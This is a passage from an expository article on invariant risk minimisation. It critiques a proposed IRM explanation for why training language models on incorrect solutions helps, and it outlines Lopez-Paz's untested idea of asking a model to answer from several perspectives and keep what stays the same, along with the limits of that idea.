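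They propose that each type of error acts as an environment, so a model trained on many types learns the reasoning that remains useful across them. But they did not train a model with an IRM penalty, and the error counts give this explanation little support. One category accounted for 71% of the errors in the mathematics data, while errors in the general-knowledge data were spread more evenly. If diverse errors were the main cause, one might expect the general-knowledge data to produce the larger gain.

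Using error types as IRM environments is also a problem because the model is learning to write the solution, so the error is part of the label. Two solutions can begin the same way, but the next step that the training data treats as correct will depend on the error type. Enforcing invariance could then penalise useful reasoning, as it did when the earlier partitions depended on the label. Other explanations for why training on incorrect solutions helps are at least as plausible. These solutions may come from harder problems, and Tian and colleagues found that training on them slowed overfitting and made the models explore more varied reasoning.

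### A proposal for testing answers across contexts

Lopez-Paz, who worked on both the original IRM paper and DomainBed, now describes the evidence for IRM over ERM as limited. He attributes IRM's difficulties to a hard optimisation problem and to labels that contain too little information to identify a stable mechanism. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and a label from DomainNet's 345 classes carries at most 8.4 bits.

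A written answer can reveal much more than a label. The label "waterbird" does not show whether a classifier looked at the bird or the water, whereas a language model might write that it doesn't recognise the bird but can see water behind it, which exposes the shortcut. This only works if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges. More informative outputs would not fix every problem with IRM, because the IRMv1 test is too weak to reject the colour-using rule even with unlimited data.

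His proposal moves the search for invariance from training to the moment when someone asks a question:

1. Ask the language model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective.
3. Ask it what stays the same across those answers.
4. Optionally, train it on the resulting answer.

For a set of symptoms, the perspectives could be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. This differs from self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote. Here the context differs between answers, and the model can compare the reasoning as well as the conclusions. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

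Lopez-Paz presents this as a sketch and reports no experiments with it. The sketch also lacks the labels that IRM uses during training to reject a constant predictor, which is invariant but inaccurate. Without labels, a vague answer could survive every change of perspective. He warns that comparing too many contexts could leave an empty answer.

The contexts of one model are also not independent sources, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges. Suppose each of three specialists is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases. But if one model plays all three and its errors come from a false claim repeated throughout its training data, all three can be wrong in 20% of cases. Changing the persona may expose errors caused by the framing of the question, but not errors that run throughout the training data. For those, he suggests consulting other models, retrieving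 outside information or running experiments. Other models help only to the extent that they don't share the errors.
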